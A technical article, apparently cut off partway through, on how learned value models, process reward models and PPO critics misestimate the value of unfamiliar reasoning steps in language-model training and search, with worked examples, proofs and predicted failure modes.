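# How value models misjudge unfamiliar reasoning steps in language-model training and search

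## Value models in language-model reasoning, and the deep reinforcement learning failure they may repeat

A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually in short steps that lead to an answer. A value model is a learned model that estimates how likely a partly written solution is to end in the right answer. Developers use these estimates during training to work out which steps deserve credit for a success, and while a model is answering to choose among candidate steps. Both uses need estimates that are accurate for problems and lines of reasoning that appeared rarely or never in the value model's training. There is reason to doubt that they will be, because in earlier research on simulated robots and video games, learned values were often far too high for unfamiliar actions, and the learning algorithms then favoured those actions.

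### A worked example

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows a model's solution to an algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model calls the numerator x, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7). The next line is 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14.

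If a solution is stopped at 5x = 2(3x − 7), the problem plus the text so far is the *prefix*. The *policy* is the language model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token or step. The *value* of the prefix is the probability that the policy reaches a correct final answer when it continues from that prefix.

To estimate a prefix's value, the model finishes the solution from that prefix several times independently. The share of completions that succeed is the *Monte Carlo value*. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), the open model Llama-3-8B completed an arithmetic solution ten times from the end of each step. Ten samples give a coarse estimate, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points if the true value is 0.5. With 256 samples, the error falls to about 3 points.

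Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prefix ending in 5x = 2(3x − 7) has a value of 0.90. Nine times in ten the policy expands the bracket correctly, and the new prefix has a value of 0.99. One time in ten it writes 5x = 6x − 7, and the value drops to 0.09, since the policy would have to correct the slip to reach the right answer. The *advantage* of a step is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. The correct step has an advantage of +0.09, and the slip has an advantage of −0.81. Advantages always sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each step, as these do.

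### Generation as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a learned value model with Monte Carlo sampling, describes the usual way to apply these terms to language models. The state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. The reward is zero until the solution ends, then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If later rewards are not discounted, the expected total reward from a prefix is the probability of success, so "value" has its standard reinforcement learning meaning here.

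V(s) is the value of prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the probability of success after taking action a from s. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Because taking action a from s always produces the same new prefix s′, the advantage equals V(s′) − V(s) for every action before the last. The same formulas work when an action is a whole reasoning step.

Researchers can also restart text generation from any intermediate prefix by feeding it back into the model, whereas most reinforcement-learning environments allow a restart only from the beginning. This lets researchers check a value model's estimate for a reasoning prefix directly, though doing so takes some computation.

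A value is always defined for a particular policy. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a problem that a strong model can solve whether its last step was right or wrong. The value is high after either step, so the steps' advantages hardly differ. The same is true for a very weak model, which fails after either step. The advantages differ clearly only under a policy that succeeds after the right step and fails after the wrong one. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate "prover" policy, chosen for how well it distinguishes between the steps taken by the model being trained.

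### Critics, outcome-supervised value models and process reward models

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that makes tokens with positive estimated advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update. It needs a value estimate at every prefix, which a model called the *critic* supplies. Developers typically start the critic as a copy of the policy, with the token-prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and then train it alongside the policy. For each solution the policy writes, the critic's loss is the squared difference between its estimates and the solution's final reward.

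PPO can also estimate advantages partly from the critic's values for later prefixes, with a parameter λ controlling how much those values count. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best in their experiments. At that setting, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate for the current prefix, so the critic's estimates for later prefixes have no effect on it.

An **outcome-supervised value model** (OVM) learns only from whether final answers are correct. It is usually trained before use and for a fixed policy. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) sample many solutions per problem, label each solution 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, and copy that label onto every step. The same prefix may therefore be labeled 1 in one solution and 0 in another. The prediction that minimizes squared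 error is the average of these labels, which is the fraction of solutions starting with that prefix that reach a correct answer. The model therefore learns to estimate each prefix's value without separate sampling from each step.

The proof covers prefixes that occur in the sample, and its precision depends on how often they occur. A long prefix rarely appears twice verbatim, so it usually has just one label, a 0 or a 1, and the network has to estimate its value by generalising across similar prefixes.

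A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with sampled continuations in *Math-Shepherd*. A "completer" model finishes the solution eight times from each step. The *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value. The *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the PRM on hard labels because those fit a standard language-modelling pipeline. They used it both to pick the best of many finished solutions and to reward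 individual steps during PPO.

Hard labels cause overestimates if one reads the PRM's score as a value. If the completer succeeds one time in ten from a given prefix, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. A PRM that fitted the hard labels perfectly would score this prefix at 0.57, more than five times its value, even with no generalisation error.

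### Step correctness is not value

The term "process reward model" has two meanings, depending on what the model estimates. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges this in a footnote and chooses the correctness of steps, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

Correctness and value behave differently after a mistake. Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a prefix that contains an error stays erroneous however the solution continues, but value can rise again. For example, an arithmetic solution in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* gives 3 × 51,290 as 153,770, when the product is 153,870. The value after this error is near zero if the policy always builds on the wrong figure, but it may be high if the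 policy often rechecks its multiplication, and it may be higher still after the correction. It is also common for a correct prefix to have almost no value, as when the policy takes a correct first step on a problem far beyond its ability.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a PRM trained on about 860,000 samples with labels from continuations to one trained on about 264,000 samples with human labels. When each PRM picked one of eight solutions, the continuation-labelled PRM had a slightly higher average accuracy, 65.9% against 64.9%, but this is weak evidence because a simple majority vote among the eight answers reached 66.2%. The continuation-labelled PRM was much worse at locating the first wrong step, with a combined accuracy score (F1) of 40.1 against 56.5. That gap fits the paper's explanation that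 continuation labels teach something closer to value than to correctness.

A PRM trained on human step labels may therefore judge a step correctly and still be a poor value model. A high score is spurious only if the policy's true chance of success from that step is low, and establishing this requires sampling continuations from that policy.

### How search uses the scores

*Guided search* means generating several candidate steps or solutions and keeping those that a value model scores highest. In its simplest form, *best-of-N*, the policy generates N complete solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. Its accuracy cannot exceed *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, coverage with eight samples was 74.7%, so even a perfect scorer would have been only about nine percentage points more accurate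 than the PRMs.

*Step-level beam search* uses the scores earlier. The system keeps a small number of prefixes, say four. The policy generates several next steps for each, the value model scores every extended prefix, and the system keeps the best four. It never returns to a discarded prefix, so a mistakenly low score does as much harm as a mistakenly high one. Ranking prefixes by value can also favor a step for the prefix it starts from more than for its own effect on the chance of success. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, the beam keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 because it starts from a promising prefix, and drops a step that raises the chance by 0.20 from a weaker one.

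*Monte Carlo tree search* can return to earlier branches. Each round starts at the problem and moves down a tree of partial solutions, favouring steps with high estimated values or few visits. It adds a new prefix, estimates its value with a value model, sampled continuations or both, and then updates the average values of the steps leading to it. The Go program AlphaGo used a similar method. *CMCTS* (2025) applies the method to mathematics and uses the probability that a PRM assigns to the label "positive" as Q, the value of an action.

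### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. If a calibrated value model gives many prefixes a score of 0.7, about 70% of continuations from them succeed. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses two common measures of calibration. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups predictions into bins, such as ten of width 0.1, and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

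Consider four prefixes and two invented value models:

| | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Prefix 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Prefix 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Prefix 4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.1025 | 0.05 |
| ECE | | 0.30 | 0 |

Model A overestimates every prefix, by up to 0.45, but ranks all four correctly. Model B has perfect ECE and a better Brier score, but is useless for choosing among the prefixes. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures such as ECE can give a good score to a predictor that returns the same average for every input. They also note that even a perfectly calibrated model doesn't usually reach a Brier score of zero. When the outcomes are single successes or failures, an exactly correct prediction of 0.5 still scores 0.25.

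Neither measure shows whether predictions are too high or too low. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds a "Positive Brier" score, which counts only predictions above the observed success rate. For Model A, it equals the ordinary Brier score because all of the model's errors are overestimates.

Best-of-N and beam search depend only on the order of the scores, but other uses need their actual values. Park and colleagues set the number of samples per problem from the estimated chance p that one sample succeeds. To have at least one correct solution with probability C, a system needs about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) samples, which is 29 for C = 0.95 and p = 0.1. If the value model's estimate of p is 0.5 instead, the formula gives 5 samples, and the real chance that at least one of them is correct is 41%.

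### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is a method for learning which action is best in each state. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the method moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is *bootstrapping*.

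Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when a neural network or similar approximator supplies the estimates, the target is too high on average even if the approximator's errors average out to zero. This happens because the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. The effect is strongest when many actions are about equally good, and it nearly vanishes when one action is clearly better than the rest. The next update fits an earlier state's estimate to the inflated target, so the error spreads from later states to earlier ones.

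In their worst-case analysis, a task of 60 steps with five actions per step tolerates only errors below 0.01, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 1. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. They expected methods that included more of the observed rewards in the target to overestimate less.

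Besides noise, value estimates can suffer from *extrapolation error*, which *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes in agents that learn from a fixed batch of recorded experience. The update takes a maximum over all actions, including actions that don't appear in the recordings. The network has to extrapolate the values of those actions, and its estimates may be arbitrarily wrong. The paper traces the error to missing data, to a training loss that weights experience by how common it is in the batch rather than how often the current policy would produce it, and to poor estimates of random transitions. The first two sources also apply to text generation, but the third doesn't, because text generation has no random transitions.

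Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard algorithm with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. In one test, a new agent learned from a million steps of varied, noisy behaviour. In another, it learned alongside the agent gathering the data, using the same records. In a third, it learned from a million steps by an expert. In every case the new agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The failure was clearest with the expert data, where the agent soon moved to actions the expert never took because the critic extrapolated high values to them.

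An agent that keeps collecting data can try an overrated action, get a poor result, and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimating an action's value can even help exploration. An agent limited to a fixed batch of data cannot make this correction, so their solution restricts it to actions that resemble those in the data.

Choosing from a finite list of actions, as language models do with tokens, does not by itself prevent the failure seen in Hopper, where actions are continuous. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested batch learning on Atari games, which have a small set of discrete actions. Existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and the algorithms with stable value estimates performed best.

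Recent papers still report this problem. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that common networks extend a rising trend in a straight line beyond the data. On one Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest learned values averaged 95%. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) studied agents that learn first from a batch of recorded data and then from live experience. Many got worse immediately after the switch. One cause they describe is that the policy moves into situations that the recorded data covers poorly, where the critic's errors mislead it before new data can correct them.

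Best-of-N and beam search take a maximum over learned scores, as Q-learning does, but they do not train the value model on the result, so errors do not spread to the value estimates of earlier steps. PPO takes no explicit maximum, and its critic can learn from the final rewards of fresh solutions. But if the critic overrates a step relative to the alternatives and the error reaches the advantage estimate, PPO still makes that step more likely. Training a policy against a frozen PRM is closer to learning from a fixed batch of data, because nothing lowers a score that turns out to be too high.

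### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the data the value model was trained on. In reasoning, the term can refer to the problem, the path or the policy.

A *new problem* is the most familiar case. Park and colleagues treat AIME, a hard American school competition, as out-of-distribution for PRMs trained on easier mathematics. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on recent science and mathematics exams, using it to choose among 100 solutions per question. Its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. This suggests that the PRM ranks finished solutions to new questions well, but it doesn't show whether the scores were accurate as probabilities.

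A *new reasoning path* can arise even on a problem that the value model has encountered many times. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that their critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution because solutions tend to start alike and then diverge. Search makes unusual paths more likely to appear because it can generate hundreds of candidates.

A *changed policy* alters the correct value of a prefix even when the text stays the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a critic's training targets come from the current policy and shift as it changes. A frozen PRM does not adjust to these changes. Park and colleagues observe that the chance of success depends on which model continues the prefix, and that a PRM does not receive this information as an input. The same score can therefore be too high for a weak policy and too low for a strong one. The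 policy being scored can be much larger than the one that produced the training labels. Wang, Li and colleagues used a completer with 7 billion parameters to label steps, then used the resulting PRMs to rank solutions by models with up to 70 billion.

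## Theory: when a value error is harmless and when it is selected

Whether a wrong value is harmful depends on how an algorithm uses it. PPO subtracts the value from a reward, guided search compares it with other values, and Q-learning trains other values on it. The mathematics of each operation leads to different predictions about when errors are harmful, which experiments can test.

### A baseline can be wrong without misleading the policy

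Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, and they estimate that direction from sampled solutions. For each token a that the policy wrote after prefix s, the method computes ∇ log π(a | s), the direction that makes the token more likely. It then multiplies this by a measure of how well the solution turned out. The simplest measure is the final reward R. Subtracting a number b(s), the *baseline*, gives

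(R − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s).

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows in one line that the baseline leaves the average unchanged. Averaged over all the tokens the policy might choose at s, the baseline term is

Σ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The baseline moves outside the sum because it is the same for every token. The token probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline term is therefore zero even if b(s) is inaccurate. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline can be any function of the states and actions that came before the token.

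The algebra problem from the previous section shows the cancellation in numbers. There the policy takes the correct step 90% of the time, which leads to a value of 0.99, and otherwise slips to 0.09. If a single parameter controls this choice through a logistic function, ∇ log π is +0.1 for the correct step and −0.9 for the slip. The expected gradient is

0.9 · 0.1 · (0.99 − b) − 0.1 · 0.9 · (0.09 − b) = 0.09 · 0.90 = 0.081.

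The average push on the policy towards the correct step is the same whether the critic outputs the true value of 0.90 or a wrong value such as 0.20 or 50.

The harm from a bad critic is extra noise in the gradient. If the true value is V and the critic outputs b, the average squared multiplier is V(1 − V) + (V − b)². For V = 0.90, this is 0.09 with an exact critic and 0.25 with a critic that outputs 0.50, so training with the second critic needs more samples to get an equally reliable gradient. The true value is usually close to the best baseline but not always equal to it, because the noise also depends on how strongly each token moves the policy.

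The proof fails if the baseline depends on the token under evaluation. If the critic scored the prefix after the step instead of before it, it would subtract 0.99 after the correct step and 0.09 after the slip. The average multiplier would be zero in both cases, so the policy would learn nothing from either. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, faced this problem because they predict a problem's value partly from the policy's internal activations as it writes a solution. To avoid it, they sample two solutions per problem and use the activations from each to compute the baseline for the other. Extra information is harmless if it doesn't depend on the token. For example, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, give their critic the reference answer, which the policy never receives.

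### Generalized advantage estimation and λ

PPO usually computes advantages with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed. It starts from the change in the critic's estimate at each token, plus any reward r received there:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

It then adds up the changes from token t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each token:

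Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

With no discounting (γ = 1), a single reward R after the final token T, and λ = 1, every value estimate after V(s_t) is added once and subtracted once. The sum therefore reduces to R − V(s_t), which is the reward minus a baseline, so the expected gradient is correct however inaccurate the critic is.

With λ below 1, the later estimates no longer cancel. Collecting terms gives

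Â_t = λ^(T−t) · R + (1 − λ) · [V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(T−t−1) · V(s_T)] − V(s_t).

The final V(s_t) is still a harmless baseline. The estimates in brackets are for prefixes that already contain token t, so their errors can depend on which token was chosen, which biases the gradient.

In the algebra example with λ = 0, PPO's advantage is the critic's estimate after the step minus its estimate before it. If the critic values the slip at 0.95 instead of 0.09, the expected gradient falls from 0.081 to 0.0036. If it values the slip at 1.00, the gradient turns negative and training makes the slip more likely.

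Even a uniform error can matter when solutions differ in length. If every estimate is too high by c, the formula shifts the advantage by −c · λ^(T−t), so tokens far from the end are penalised less and the error favours longer solutions.

The weight on the real outcome, λ^(T−t), shrinks quickly with distance from the end of the solution. At λ = 0.99, it is about 0.00004 at 1,000 tokens from the end. *Le Critique* (2026), a study of critics in language-model training, tested λ = 0.999888, which keeps about 40% of the outcome's weight at the first token of an 8,192-token solution. It notes that several earlier comparisons tested λ = 1 against much smaller values, at which the outcome had little weight. Those comparisons are therefore poor evidence about mild bootstrapping. *Length-adaptive GAE* keeps the first token's weight on the outcome from shrinking as solutions get longer by setting λ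 = 1 − 1/(αL) for a solution of L tokens. That weight is then about e^(−1/α), which is 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5.

Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so batch size can help to tell the two apart. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic and uses the average reward of several solutions to the same problem as its baseline. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. At α = 0.1, where PPO relies almost entirely on its critic for early tokens, GRPO was ahead once batches reached about 1,000 solutions. At α = 0.5 and 1.5, the two methods tied at the largest batch size. This would be expected if bootstrapping adds bias. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead over 200 steps at 65,536 trajectories per batch, so the critic's noise reduction can outweigh its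 bias even with very large batches.

Qi and colleagues tested λ more directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach a nearly perfect score on such a set. With a modified version of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. The critic had been producing values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and restricting its values to that range made training stable at λ = 0.99 as well.

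Credit within a single solution can still be inaccurate when λ is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO* that the advantages of two neighbouring tokens then differ by exactly the change in the critic's estimate between them. In a solution that fails after the algebra slip, true values give the slip an advantage of −0.90 and the next step −0.09. If the critic instead assigns 0.95 to the prefix after the slip, the next step gets −0.95, a bigger penalty than the slip itself. The error lowers the advantage of every possible next step by the same amount, so its effect cancels over many samples, but a batch may contain that prefix only once. Wang and colleagues also measured how often critics get the direction of change right, which a later section covers.

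### What clipping and normalisation change

The cancellation is exact for the first update on a fresh batch. PPO typically reuses the batch for several more updates, and the policy moves away from the version that wrote the solutions. To correct for this, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also *clips* the ratio, so a token stops contributing to the gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 1 − ε. The baseline terms of the remaining tokens may no longer sum to zero, so critic errors can bias the update even at λ = 1.

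Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive an upper bound on PPO's error that separates these effects. The term for critic bias vanishes at λ = 1, but the terms for batch reuse, policy drift and clipping remain. Each of these grows with the square of the largest advantage estimate, so a very inaccurate critic still loosens the bound. The proof assumes a well-behaved critic trained on final outcomes and does not cover neural networks in general.

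Clipping also lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping stops it, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied GRPO with rewards assigned by coin flip. The advantages averaged zero, but clipping still made the policy less varied, so pure noise in the advantages can change a policy systematically when clipping is used. Chen and colleagues dispute an earlier explanation that clipping bias accounts for the accuracy gains some models show under random rewards, because their analysis finds that the bias carries no useful learning signal.

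A training collapse at λ = 1 does not by itself show that the critic's values caused it. In the test by Qi and colleagues, standard PPO collapsed even at λ = 1, but training became stable when they replaced the limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in probability.

*Advantage normalisation* subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. In a large batch the mean is almost constant, so subtracting it alone does little harm, but dividing can greatly amplify critic noise. Suppose every solution in a batch succeeds and the critic's estimate is 0.97 for half of the prefixes and 0.99 for the other half. The raw advantages are 0.03 and 0.01, but after normalisation they are +1 and −1. The whole training signal now comes from a trivial difference between two estimates, and half of the tokens have negative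 advantages even though every solution succeeded. Qi and colleagues removed normalisation for these reasons, and accuracy improved on competition problems outside the training set.

Dividing by a standard deviation can also change the average direction of the gradient. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this for GRPO-style groups when rewards are not simply right or wrong. In an invented example, three equally likely answers have rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 and are sampled in pairs. Normalisation keeps only which answer in each pair did better. The middle answer does better as often as it does worse, so its average normalised advantage is zero. The true gradient would make it less likely, because its reward is well below the average of 0.37.

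GRPO's baseline has a different problem, which is selection bias. Groups in which every solution fails or every solution succeeds produce no gradient. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantage estimates in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. A group's average success rate is an unbiased estimate of the policy's success rate only when all groups are counted. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the average over all groups of eight solutions is 5%, but the average over the groups that produce a gradient is about 15%.

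### The optimizer's curse

Guided search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so it tends to keep those whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value and choose the top one. They showed that the chosen option's true value is, on average, lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

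*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner is the candidate with the highest score, and the best candidate is the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's overestimate, which averages zero because the scores are unbiased.

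As in Q-learning, the effect is largest when all the true values are equal. In that case, if the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's average overestimate is 0.1 times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this maximum as 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. For N = 64 it is 2.34. The average overestimates are therefore about 0.10, 0.18 and 0.23, respectively. The overestimate grows slowly with N because the expected maximum never exceeds √(2 ln N), a standard bound that appears in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

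In this case the overestimate does not reduce accuracy, because every candidate is equally good. It matters only if something else uses the score, such as a rule that stops the search when a score passes 0.9.

When the candidates' true values differ, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. For normally distributed values with standard deviation s and independent errors with standard deviation e, Hu and Tang give the real share as s²/(s² + e²). With s = e = 0.1, half of the lead is real. Among 16 candidates, the winner's score is 0.25 above average and its true value is 0.125 above. Among 64, the figures are 0.33 and 0.17. Adding candidates inflates the winner's score but also raises its true value, so ordinary noise cannot explain a search that gets worse as it considers more candidates.

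Hu and Tang tested the formula on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the version with the best score on a small set of questions. Across nine settings, the formula's prediction of the share of the winner's lead that was real was off by 0.06 on average, or by 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the observed one. With 16 test questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. The models were selecting instructions rather than reasoning steps, but the selection works the same way.

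Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected a simulation from their original paper that had shown the overestimate shrinking too quickly as the true values move apart. In the corrected version, with three options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

A value error does less damage when the candidate steps share it. If a value model overrates a whole problem, all the candidate steps for that problem gain equally and their order does not change. Errors specific to one reasoning path do the damage because they can change that order.

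Unfamiliar paths are a particular concern if their scores are noisier. Suppose eight prefixes have equal value, but the scores of seven familiar ones have typical errors of 0.05 and the score of one unfamiliar one has a typical error of 0.2. The unfamiliar prefix gets the highest score about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all eight scores were equally noisy, even though its score is right on average. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score towards the value expected beforehand, and shrinking less reliable scores more. If all the scores are equally reliable, this corrects the highest score without changing which candidate is chosen. It can change the choice only if the system can tell which scores are less reliable.

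### Rare errors can dominate a search

A few very large errors are more dangerous than many small ones. Suppose one candidate prefix in 100 is dead, meaning the policy cannot succeed from it, but the value model scores it above every sound prefix. The chance that at least one such prefix appears among N candidates is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 7.7% for 8 candidates and about 47% for 64. If the search keeps only the top prefix in each of ten rounds of 64 candidates, the chance that it picks a dead one at least once is 99.8%.

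Searching over more prefixes can make the result worse than not searching. If we assume for simplicity that every sound prefix has a value of 0.80, a prefix picked at random leads to success 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the winner among 8 and 42% for the winner among 64.

This flaw would barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test. If the value model is exact on the other 99 prefixes, its average squared error is at most 0.01.

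Keeping several prefixes helps only if the error is short-lived. For example, a beam might hold four prefixes with 16 extensions each, and one of the four might be dead. If the value model gives the dead prefix's extensions low scores at the next step, the beam drops that prefix and continues from the other three. But if those extensions outscore all the others, they take all four places in the next round.

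A real value model probably has both ordinary noise and rare large errors. Accuracy would then rise at first as the search considers more candidates, and fall once the search is wide or long enough to find the large errors. The search experiments described later test for this turning point.

Training a policy on a PRM's scores also selects for highly scored text, because each update makes such text more likely. Ranking accuracy alone does not predict how well this training will work. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in policy-gradient training.

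### Why outcome-trained critics lack the Q-learning loop

Q-learning builds up overestimates because it combines a maximum with bootstrapping. Suppose that each prefix has 16 possible next steps of equal value, and that every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. A target equal to the highest of the 16 estimates is too high by 0.18 on average. If estimates one level back are trained on such targets, their maximum is too high by 0.35, and the excess reaches 0.53 one level further back. If the targets used the average of the 16 estimates instead, the expected excess would be zero at every level.

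A critic trained on final outcomes has neither part of this loop, because its target at every prefix of a solution is R, which contains no maximum and no other estimate. An overrated prefix can still raise the estimates of similar prefixes, since one network produces them all, but its estimate is not part of their targets. When new attempts from the overrated prefix fail, training on them also lowers its estimate.

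However, many PPO implementations bootstrap the critic. They set its target to the GAE advantage plus the old critic's estimate, and when λ is below 1 this target contains the old critic's later estimates. Qi and colleagues found that such a critic soon predicted almost all the variation in its targets while policy training remained unstable. The critic was matching its own earlier output. Training the critic on final outcomes, while keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy's advantages, made learning faster and more stable.

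Bootstrapping alone passes errors backwards without favouring overestimates, because the targets follow the tokens the policy sampled. The full loop also requires selection. A developer could add selection explicitly by training a value model on the highest score that a tree search finds below each prefix. Selection can also arise through the policy. If bootstrapped advantages steer the policy towards overrated prefixes, the critic's next targets contain more of those overestimates. The actor and critic in Fujimoto and colleagues' Hopper experiments failed in a similar way. Fresh final rewards work against this drift, so it should be strongest when λ is low or when training reuses a fixed set of old solutions. Limiting estimates to between 0 and 1 prevents the runaway values seen in robotics but still allows a prefix with no chance of success to score 0.99.

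### Predictions for each use

| Use of the value | Expected failure | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with λ = 1 | Noisier gradients with the right average direction, apart from the effects of clipping and normalisation | Better values help most with small batches, and the benefit shrinks as batches grow |
| Advantage with λ below 1 | The policy moves towards tokens that lead to overrated prefixes | Results worsen as λ falls, and larger batches do not repair them |
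| Selection with small independent errors | The winner's score is too high, but the choice still improves | The gap between the winner's score and its Monte Carlo value grows slowly with N, while accuracy rises or levels off |
| Selection with rare large errors | Search finds and keeps dead prefixes | Accuracy falls with more candidates or rounds while coverage rises, and chosen prefixes combine high scores with Monte Carlo values near zero |
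| Bootstrapped targets with selection | Overestimates build up from later prefixes to earlier ones | Estimates climb above Monte Carlo values during training, and the excess disappears when final outcomes replace the targets |

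## The VinePPO study: critics compared with and replaced by Monte Carlo rollouts

These predictions depend on how large a real critic's errors are and where they occur. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured both by checking a PPO critic against hundreds of sampled continuations. The critic was poor at comparing steps, and replacing it with sampled estimates during training produced a better policy. It is less clear that the critic's errors caused PPO's weaker result.

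### Measuring the critic

The study used two open models, DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) and RhoMath (1.1 billion), and two problem sets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems from school competitions). Each model first learned to imitate worked solutions from the training set, then went through reinforcement learning.

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the reference value of each prefix from 256 Monte Carlo continuations, with a standard error of at most 0.03. This is precise enough to detect a critic error of 0.1, but not to tell which of two steps is better when their values differ by 0.02.

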